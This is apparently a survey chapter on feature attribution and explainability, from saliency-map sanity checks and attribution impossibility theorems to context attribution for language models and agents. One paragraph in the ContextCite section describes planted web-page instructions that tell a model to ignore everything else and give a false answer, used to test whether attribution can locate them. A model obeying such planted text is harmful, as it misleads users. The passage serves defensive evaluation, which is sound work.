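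Scrambling the network's layers substantially changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were scrambled. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

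With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. But the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which someone looking only at the map's brightness could have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise without learning anything useful about the classes. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a casual viewer might have found convincing.

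Later work weakened these conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the digit is the only object in such an image, so even an untrained network responds to it, and similar maps for the trained and untrained networks could both be correct. They removed the bottom half from some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. On this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. They also added shapes to digit images and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network was trained to name.

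The test would also give excellent scores to maps of pure random noise, because two such maps have nothing in common, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it whether their weights are learned or random, so the lake should be dark in both maps.

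When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients. It did worse than both under weight randomisation, so at least one of the two tests must be a poor way to rank methods.

Failing the test still deserves attention when the trained and scrambled networks should use different parts of the image. Passing it is weaker evidence, because Grad-CAM passed despite the error Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in it.

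### Faults that heatmaps exposed

Explanations have exposed serious faults in real models. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs. Its heatmaps for "horse" highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it reported a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. They also grouped the heatmaps of many images by similarity. The tagged photographs stood out, so an analyst could have noticed them without suspecting a tag in advance.

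*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different sources. The networks did very well on new images from those sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the X-rays, which have nothing to do with the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues edited the images, for example by swapping markers between positive and negative cases, the networks' outputs changed.

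In both studies, the heatmap suggested a fault and an edit to the image confirmed it. The fall in accuracy at other hospitals had already suggested that something was wrong with the X-ray networks, and the maps helped to show what.

### Planted faults

Such stories don't show how often explanations miss a fault, because people can't report faults they never found. To measure this, researchers deliberately build a fault into a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as if they contained the matching animal, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background.

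Most of the 15 attribution methods tested put considerable weight on the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the background, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, which did best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, scored 0.06 and 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a looser standard, but it used each method's own map of the empty background, so it partly compared the method with itself.

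Wrong labels were harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the map of a mislabelled image with the map of the same image from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so an engineer looking at the maps would have had little chance of spotting the bad labels.

In both cases, the testers knew what they had planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked what happens when the person using the explanation does not know what was planted. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, only in images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the artefact to other images moved more than 85% of them into that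 class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

Attribution methods could detect the tag and the stripes when the tester already suspected the artefact and looked at images that contained it, but they were less effective for the blur. When the tester had only images without the artefact, the maps from faulty and normal networks were too similar to reveal the problem reliably. This is to be expected, because a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

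Maps could also give false alarms, highlighting a tag in an image even when the network was normal and the tag had almost no effect on its decisions. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to add and remove the tag and see how the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

People may not act on the information in a map. In the 2020 experiment, 54 participants rated whether a company should sell each network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for the network that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, and some participants recommended selling it. Participants firmly rejected the network with wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong.

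The 2022 study had 200 participants and warned only some of them about possible artefacts. No explanation method helped the unwarned participants detect the faulty networks. The only method that helped those who were warned tests for a concept the user names in advance, and it worked only for visible artefacts.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults. It measures how much explanations of faulty networks differ from those of normal ones. A difference that software can measure may be useful even if people overlook it, but an engineer with a single suspect network usually has no normal copy to compare it with.

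The horse photographs don't contradict the 2022 results. The tag was already in the collection, so some heatmaps could highlight it, and sorting many heatmaps made the pattern easier to see. An engineer who doesn't know what to look for should therefore examine explanations for many varied inputs, including images from every source the model will be used on. Even then, a blurred background or another diffuse artefact may go unnoticed.

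### When methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods and get conflicting results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they encountered such disagreements in their work. The researchers also compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. They checked how many top features each pair of methods shared, and whether those features had the same order and sign. The methods often disagreed, particularly on complex models.

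When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, most described personal rules of thumb. Some preferred a method because it was newer or had a stronger theory behind it, or because its results matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when looking for faults, because if a model relies on a source tag, a faithful explanation will look wrong.

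Different versions of a single method can also give conflicting results. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' 2026 comparison, Shapley scores with a zero baseline ranked features quite differently from variants that drew replacement values from real data. These differences follow from how each version defines its baseline. A majority vote across methods would not show which ranking is right, because most of the methods could share similar baselines that don't fit the question.

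Some disagreements between methods disappear once the engineer states the question precisely. If two methods give different scores to the declined applicant's debt, and the applicant wants to know whether paying it off would help, the bank can run the model again with low debt.

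## Limits that no choice of attribution method removes

Even when attribution methods agree on every score, the scores may not answer the applicant's question. The first two banks' models both give the declined applicant scores of 0.40 and 0.30, but only the first bank would approve the loan once the applicant paid off the debt.

Many other models of the form 0.1 + *sa* + *tb* + *kab*, where *k* is the size of the interaction, share these scores. A method that splits the interaction equally gives the missed payment a score of *s* + *k*/2 and high debt a score of *t* + *k*/2, so it gives the three models below the same scores.

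| Interaction *k* | Model | Score for high debt | Risk after paying off the debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.4ab | 0.30 | 0.3 | approve |
| 0 | 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b | 0.30 | 0.5 | decline |
| −0.4 | 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.5b − 0.4ab | 0.30 | 0.7 | decline |

Paying off the debt lowers the risk by 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the model. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that Shapley values recover a model's structure only if the model is additive, that is, a sum of functions of one feature each. In any other model, the single-feature scores include the effects of interactions between features.

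### Identical scores for opposite behaviour

Additive models have their own problem. Suppose two lenders use the amount of debt instead of a yes or no, and an applicant owes £10,000. The risk changes linearly between the amounts shown.

| Debt | Risk, lender A | Risk, lender B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| £8,000 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| £10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a baseline of no debt, any complete method gives the debt a score of 0.40 for both lenders, because debt is the only feature and the scores must add up to 0.50 − 0.10. But if the applicant pays off £2,000, lender A approves the loan, while lender B's risk estimate rises.

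Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), proved a general theorem of this kind. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that in an additive model, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

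- The question is about the model's behaviour in some region around the case, and part of the baseline lies outside that region.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the region with a compensating change outside it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, a test based only on the attributions cannot distinguish two kinds of local behaviour better than random guessing.

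The proof uses additive models. Linearity makes the score for debt depend only on the debt function. Completeness makes that score equal the function's value for this applicant minus its average over the baseline. The function's shape near the applicant therefore affects the score only through the average, and a change elsewhere can cancel that effect. So for any two local behaviours, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have identical attributions.

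Suppose someone reads the attributions for lender A's model and answers "a small repayment helps" 70% of the time. Lender B's model has the same attributions, so they must give that answer 70% of the time for B too. They are then right 70% of the time about A, where a small repayment does help, and 30% of the time about B, where it doesn't. The two rates add up to 100%, as they would for someone who ignored the attributions and guessed.

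This worst-case result shows that misleading pairs of models exist, but not how often training produces them. A model as odd as lender B's may be rare. A bank could rule out such models by requiring that risk never falls as debt rises, but then it would already know the direction of the effect and wouldn't need the attribution score to find it.

The theorem is also about the attributions for a single input. At a debt of £8,000, the scores are 0.32 for lender A and 0.60 for lender B, so an engineer who computed attributions for many debts would see the difference. This is consistent with Bordt and von Luxburg's result that an additive model can be recovered from its scores across inputs.

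The theorem doesn't rule out every task. If the engineer knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by the feature's difference from its baseline value gives its weight, which predicts the effect of any change to that feature. The gradient isn't a complete attribution, and for a smooth model it gives the effect of a very small change, though not necessarily of a £2,000 repayment. A complete attribution also gives the difference between the applicant's risk and the baseline's, since its scores add up to it.

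Newer methods may not meet the theorem's assumptions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, learns scores that matter only relative to each other. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing else in the method, so the scores have no meaningful total and the method isn't complete. It isn't linear either. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that isn't evidence that its scores answer a particular question.

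Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, then running the model repeatedly to solve it. A lender can find out whether a £2,000 repayment would be enough with one run, with the debt set to £8,000. Broader questions take more runs, such as whether any modest change to the application would reverse the decision. If 10% of such changes would, an engineer who tested 30 at random would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. SHAP and LIME also run the model many times, but they reduce the results to one number per feature, which can discard the answer.

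### Rankings that change with retraining

So far the model has stayed fixed, but banks retrain their models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied what retraining does to the ranking of collinear features, which are so strongly correlated that a model can largely use one in place of another. They proved that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

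- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. This is different from the completeness axiom, which is about the sum of the scores.

The proof assumes that training can produce one model that scores feature *j* above feature *k*, and another that scores *k* above *j*. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say *j* above *k*. If the ranking is stable, it also puts *j* above *k* for the second model. But the second model gives *k* the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

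Suppose that in the loan population, people with only a missed payment default as often as people with only high debt. The models 0.1 + 0.6a and 0.1 + 0.6b then predict equally well, and random choices during training may decide which one the bank gets. For the declined applicant, marginal SHAP gives all the credit, 0.30, to the missed payment under the first model and to the debt under the second. This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that training can produce both models.

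Conditional SHAP narrows the gap between the two scores, but their order still reverses. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that the theorem also applies to conditional SHAP when the two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal positions.

Correlation between features isn't enough to make their ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, although the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as length of credit history did. Instability also requires some randomness in training. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, all 50 of their models gave the same ranking.

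To see how common the problem is, they surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the random seed. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, they ranked the two features in every model by average absolute SHAP value. A pair's flip rate is the share of models that disagree with the majority ranking. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that three or more of the 20 models disagreed.

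| Number of features | Datasets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| All | 77 | 52 (68%) |

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is close to 10%. But the figure could also be too high. A pair with a true flip rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, and one such pair is enough to classify the whole dataset as unstable. With 30 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 90%. This may partly explain why datasets with many features look so much worse. The survey also doesn't show whether the unstable pairs were among the most important features, and benchmark datasets may not resemble a bank's own data.

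In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across 50 models, so their order of importance was nearly random. In a simulation of loan refusals with five correlated kinds of income, the top-ranked reason for 43% of declined applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used. This matters wherever a lender must state its reasons for refusing a loan.

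### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds and averaging each feature's importance over them. If the difference between two averages is small compared with its random variation, they report a tie. This gives up completeness in exchange for stability.

The number of models needed depends on how close the two features' scores are. Let Δ be the average difference between the scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to another. The bank needs about 2.71σ²/Δ² models to order the features correctly at least 95% of the time. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two tumour measurements, Δ is about 0.15σ, so the formula gives about 120 models. With 25 models, this pair still had a flip rate of about 30%.

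An average over models describes the training procedure, but only one model made the decision. If half of all seeds produce the model 0.1 + 0.6a and half produce 0.1 + 0.6b, the average marginal score is 0.15 for each problem. Suppose the bank uses the first model, which ignores debt. An applicant who learned that both problems counted equally might pay off the debt, and the bank would decline the application again. For questions about a particular model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's own scores beside the average, with a warning that the order is unstable.

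The average better suits a scientist or a bank's model validator who wants to know which features tend to matter in this kind of model. A tie between two features is useful to them because it shows that the data don't support preferring either.

### From the model to the world

People often read an attribution as a fact about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data, such as which features of a smartphone customers prefer.

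Drawing a conclusion about the world from an explanation of a model requires the model to have learned the right relationship and the explanation to be accurate about what the model learned. A claim that changing a feature would change the outcome also needs causal assumptions that neither the model nor the explanation can supply.

A feature can matter to an accurate model without being related to the outcome. Suppose one branch of a bank always records debts £1,000 too high. A good model for predicting default would use the branch to correct the figure, and a faithful attribution would give the branch a nonzero score, even if default rates were the same at every branch.

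In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino tested how far explanations recover the relationships in simulated data. The post gives their own views, not necessarily the Bank's. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

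On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network. They explained each model with SHAP, LIME and two global methods. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy drops, and partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with a feature. They compared each method's feature ranking with the ranking by the true weights, and ran the experiment 500 times.

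With independent features, the agreement was close to 1 (an identical order). With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and was negative in some runs. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved into it.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but their experiment doesn't test this directly. They compared the explanations with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. If a neural network relied on the wrong one of two correlated features, a faithful explanation would rank that feature highly and so score badly. The fall in agreement therefore combines the models' errors with the explanations' errors. Comparing the explanations of the linear regression with its own fitted coefficients would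 have helped separate the two.

The simulation is still a strong warning against using attributions to learn about the world, because the relationship was as simple as possible and the data were plentiful. A credit analyst who wanted to know what causes default could be badly misled by one ranking from one model.

Ragodos and colleagues found mismatches even with independent features, an accurate model and a linear relationship. One reason is that SHAP measures the effect of a feature's difference from its average. In the second bank's model, an applicant with no missed payment gets a marginal SHAP score of 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.20 for that feature, although missed payments raise the risk. The negative score is correct because this applicant's clean record lowered the estimate, but it would be wrong to read it as the direction of the feature's effect. Cickovic and Serafino probably didn't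 see this problem because they compared overall feature rankings.

Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP score by the feature's difference from its average. In the second bank's model, this gives −0.20/−0.5 = 0.4, the correct weight. In the original loan model, it gives 0.22/0.5 = 0.44 for the declined applicant's missed payment. The true effect of a missed payment is 0.6 with high debt and 0.2 without it, so 0.44 is wrong in both cases. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also showed promise in their tests, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. They advise researchers to use explanations to propose hypotheses and then test them by other means.

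### Interaction scores

Reporting interactions separately solves the problem with the first and second banks. At the first bank, paying off the debt removes both the debt's separate effect of 0.1 and the interaction of 0.4, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3, which is the correct answer.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that scores for groups of up to *n* features recover any model whose interactions involve at most *n* features. But this can take a very large number of scores. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) notes that a full breakdown has 2^d parts for *d* features, which is why researchers usually stop at small groups. Even groups of up to three would give 4,525 scores for a model with 30 features. Stopping at small groups can also leave a lot out. For example, a random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict income relied on interactions among many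 features at once.

A method that scores interactions only up to a certain size needs a rule for handling larger ones, and the usual axioms no longer determine that rule. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an example with 11 workers. One person alone produces nothing. In a team of two or more, each member adds 1 unit of output, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Three ways of scoring pairs give the following results.

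| Method | Interaction score for each pair |
|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor index | +0.1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.09 |

Tsai and colleagues prefer the negative score because cooperation problems reduce the output of any larger team. But the work needs at least two people, which a positive score would reflect. A single number for each pair can't represent both facts. For models with only two features, such as the loan model, all three methods agree on the interaction.

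A negative interaction can also arise in different ways, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out. Compare two models:

- 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b − 0.4ab: either problem raises the risk to 0.5, and the second adds nothing.
- 0.1 + 0.4a − 0.4ab: a missed payment raises the risk to 0.5, but having *b* as well cancels the increase.

In the first model, the features substitute for each other, while in the second model, one feature switches the other off. The interaction score is −0.4 in both. In this case, the features' separate effects show the difference, so a report that gives an interaction score should also give the separate effects.

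Interaction scores don't remove the limit in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because the models in its proof have no interactions. Lenders A and B use only debt, so there is no interaction to measure.

### Grouped features and causal variants

Cickovic and Serafino recommend sorting correlated features into groups, such as "credit behaviour", and reporting one score per group. This works well against the instability that Caraker and colleagues describe. The models 0.1 + 0.6a and 0.1 + 0.6b depend on different problems, but the total marginal score for a and b is 0.30 in both.

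The group score doesn't show the applicant which problem to fix, however. It also depends on whether the method adds up individual scores or treats the group as a single feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three problems are all present and 0 otherwise. Against a baseline with no problems, each problem has a Shapley value of 1/3, so two of them add up to 2/3. If the method treats those two as a single feature, there are only two players and the group gets 1/2. An engineer who reports a group score should therefore state which calculation it comes from. As Cickovic and Serafino acknowledge, choosing sensible groups can become a research project when there are many correlated features.

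Causal versions of SHAP need a diagram of which features affect which others. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows how to compute one such version exactly and extends it to interactions. Better computation does not remove the need for the diagram, which Cickovic and Serafino say most practical projects lack. They also consider causal and conditional SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many features.

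Even a correct causal diagram would not remove the limits on what attribution scores can show about a model. When the features are independent and do not affect one another, causal, conditional and marginal SHAP all give the same scores, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to all three. When two features have equal effects and the same position in the diagram, the diagram gives no reason to rank either higher, and retraining can still reverse their order.

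## Attribution and rules for language models

A large language model takes a text as input and generates another, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens before it. To attribute an answer to the input text, someone first has to decide what counts as a feature and which number the attribution scores should explain.

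The features can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. A single token often means little, and a long file has thousands of them, so many methods score sentences. A method can explain the probability of one word or of a whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a bank gives a language model an applicant's file and the model writes "Decline, because of a missed payment". The probability of "Decline" reflects the decision, but the probability of the full sentence also reflects the wording, so a passage in the file that affected only the wording could get a high score.

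### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score the parts of a context, which is the material a user supplies along with a question. The method works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences, and choose a statement from the model's answer to explain.
2. Make 32 copies of the context, keeping or removing each sentence with equal probability.
3. For each copy, compute the probability *p* that the model would produce the same statement, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
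4. Use the Lasso to fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present.
5. Report the coefficients as the sentences' scores.

This is close to LIME with equal weight on every copy. Suppose one sentence in a loan file reports the missed payment and another the high debt. The probability of "Decline" is 0.1 with neither sentence, 0.3 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second and 0.8 with both. The log-odds are −2.20, −0.85, −1.39 and 1.39. The first sentence adds 1.35 without the second and 2.77 with it. If all four versions are equally common and there is no Lasso penalty, the first sentence's score is the average of these two effects, 2.06. The second sentence scores 1.52. As with Shapley values, the scores don't show that the two sentences interact.

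Thirty-two copies can be enough for a long text because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, a statement about Antarctica's weather came from a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect. The same 32 runs can be reused for every other statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the runs take 32 times the computing resources needed to generate the answer. This may be an overestimate, since a model can usually score an existing text faster than it can write one.

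One test measures how well the scores rank the effects of removing random sets of sentences, where 1 is a perfect result. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured ContextCite at 0.87 to 0.97 on three datasets with Llama 3 8B, and 0.77 to 0.90 with the larger model Qwen3 32B. They point out that this test closely resembles what ContextCite is fitted to do.

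A more independent test of ContextCite used planted instructions. An attacker can hide a command in a web page, such as an order to ignore everything else and give a false answer. When such attacks succeeded, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. Because the testers knew what had caused the answer, this is good evidence that the method can find a single dominant influence.

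### When a supporting passage gets a low score

ContextCite looks for text that caused a statement, which may differ from text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe cases where a supporting sentence gets a low score:

- Several sentences contain the same fact. The answer then changes only when all of them are missing. With five such sentences, a random copy omits all five once in 32 times, so there is a 36% chance that none of the 32 copies does.
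- The statement follows from an earlier part of the answer. If the model has written "He was born in 1990", it can add "He is 34 years old" without returning to the context.
- The model already knew the fact from its training.

Trinh and colleagues studied the last case by training three models further on cybersecurity documents. They compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after this training. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. They also tried to use the scores to identify which passages a model had learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

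Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a failure, but the new rankings may be correct for a method that measures the effect of removing text. Once a model can produce a fact without the passage that contains it, removing that passage should affect its answer less. The danger is that someone who takes a low score to mean "irrelevant" could discard the passage needed to check the answer.

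### The dispute over attention weights

Transformer language models contain many attention heads. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from it. Running the model already produces these weights, so they seem to offer an explanation without extra computation.

In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued against using attention weights to explain a model's predictions. They found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and could often be changed without substantially changing the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the original weights could still be informative even if other weights gave the same output, because a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. The two sides disagreed partly about what an explanation has to do.

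Later researchers have asked the narrower question of whether attention weights predict what happens when text is removed. In the ContextCite tests, averaging the weights over all heads worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore introduced AT2, a method that learns a coefficient for each head so that the weighted attention predicts the effects of removing text.

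AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each answer, even on a language model for which average attention did poorly. Training it took the equivalent of 64,000 runs of the language model, as many as ContextCite would use on 2,000 answers. After that, each attribution took less than half the time of a single run. Raw attention weights are thus unreliable as explanations, but they contain information that a method can learn to use.

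AT2 needs the model's attention weights, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide. The method in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) needs only the probabilities of the output tokens. It uses the results so far to choose which parts of the context to test next, and needs up to 30% fewer runs than existing approaches for similar quality.

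### Finding combinations of passages

Some questions require facts from two documents that are of little use separately. Linear scores divide this joint effect between the documents. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) look for such interactions instead. They mask random parts of the input, record the model's outputs, fit boosted trees to those outputs, and use a formula to extract the strongest interactions from the trees.

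The search is feasible because when an interaction among many features is important, interactions among smaller sets of those features usually are too, and boosted trees are good at learning such patterns. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features in an input of 100. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many, and on average it matched the model's outputs 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate. It still needs far more runs than ContextCite's 32, so it makes most sense when there is reason to suspect that passages interact.

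*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) considers using SPEX to check whether a model combines facts from different documents. It notes that human annotators marked the relevant evidence as a flat set of words, and questions whether combinations suit the way people think about evidence.

### A study of neglected video

Attribution can also show that a model makes little use of part of its input. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) computed approximate Shapley values for six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each video frame and each word as a feature, and attributed the model's score for the correct answer's letter to these features. They removed frames by blacking them out and words by replacing them with spaces. They added up the absolute Shapley values for the video, the question and the answer options.

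In all but one model, the video consistently contributed less than its share. One of the datasets, EgoSchema, contains questions meant to be unanswerable without watching the whole video. On these questions, the video accounted for 9% of the total contribution in the model FrozenBiLM, compared with 33% for the question and 58% for the answer options.

These shares depend on how many features each part has. FrozenBiLM saw only ten frames, and when Pollard and Wray compared average scores per feature, the video's share rose to 31%, close to an equal third. For models that see over a hundred frames, the per-feature average can understate the video's contribution, because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical and split the credit, leaving each with a small score. The study gives good reason to suspect that the models neglect the video, and an engineer can test this by withholding the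 video and counting how many answers change.

### From inputs to internal components

The same approach works on a model's internal parts by treating them as the features and switching them off. Butler and colleagues did this with the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B on a multiple-choice exam. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions also let them remove more heads than linear scores did. The result shows which heads matter together on that exam, but not what any of them computes.

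Other researchers try to find out what a model's parts do by looking for circuits, small sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour, or by breaking the network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *From Features to Actions* that this work still explains behaviour at a single step of inference.

An attribution graph records how influence passes through intermediate points to the output. In some graphs, these points are the model's internal components. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead use pieces of text, including text the model has already written. For each new piece, an ordinary attribution method scores all the text before it. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1, then multiply these shares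 along each path and add the products.

Suppose the bank's model reads the two sentences in the loan file, writes "This applicant is high risk", and then writes "Decline". The shares might be:

| Piece of text | From the missed-payment sentence | From the debt sentence | From "high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| "Decline" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The two sentences have equal direct influence on "Decline". When indirect influence through the graph is included, the missed payment's share is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58 and the debt's is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. Walker and Ewetz report that tracing influence this way improved scores on faithfulness tests by 40% on average.

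The paper acknowledges that the graph is an abstraction and not a direct picture of the model's internal computation. The graph assumes that influence combines linearly, and it leaves out negative influence because negative values made the totals unstable. If the file also contained the sentence "the missed payment was the bank's error", and that sentence made a refusal less likely, the graph would omit it, even though an applicant contesting the decision would want to see it.

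*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores how much each step of a model's written reasoning depends on earlier steps. In tests on four reasoning models, its scores predicted the models' behaviour better than those of other methods, and the first and last steps seemed especially influential. The method assumes linear effects, and by default it removes only one step at a time, so it can miss a point that appears twice in the reasoning.

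### How far rule extraction reaches

Rules are easiest to extract when a language model has few possible outputs. A model trained to sort messages into categories resembles the classifiers in earlier sections. *J-Miner* (2026) aims to recover the decision logic of such models as compact rules.

In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) apply rules to systems that search for documents and pass them to a language model. They describe their proposal as the first of its kind. A natural rule for such a system would be "if the payment record is among the documents, the answer is 'Decline'". Testing every combination of documents takes a lot of computation, so they developed ways to speed up the search for rules.

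Rules can also describe when a model succeeds. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) has a language model compare batches of successes and failures and suggest yes-or-no properties that might separate them. Boosted trees and SHAP then help select a short list of conditions, joined by "or", that predicts success. The method then searches the network for components connected with each condition. The rules can use only properties that a person or the language model has proposed, and they predict whether an answer will be right rather than what it will be.

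All this work reduces the output to something simple, such as a category, a particular answer or success at a task, and none of it covers open-ended text.

### What input scores miss about agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a booking system and reading the results. Each action depends partly on text the agent wrote earlier, so an attribution method that scores the whole history in one pass may identify the latest summary of a fact and miss its source.

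*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The agent based this claim on a health problem the customer had mentioned and an insurance record it had looked up. Single-pass attribution gave the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance. The paper's method takes the top-scoring earlier messages, scores what each depended on, and continues back until it reaches the user's messages or the system's instructions. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

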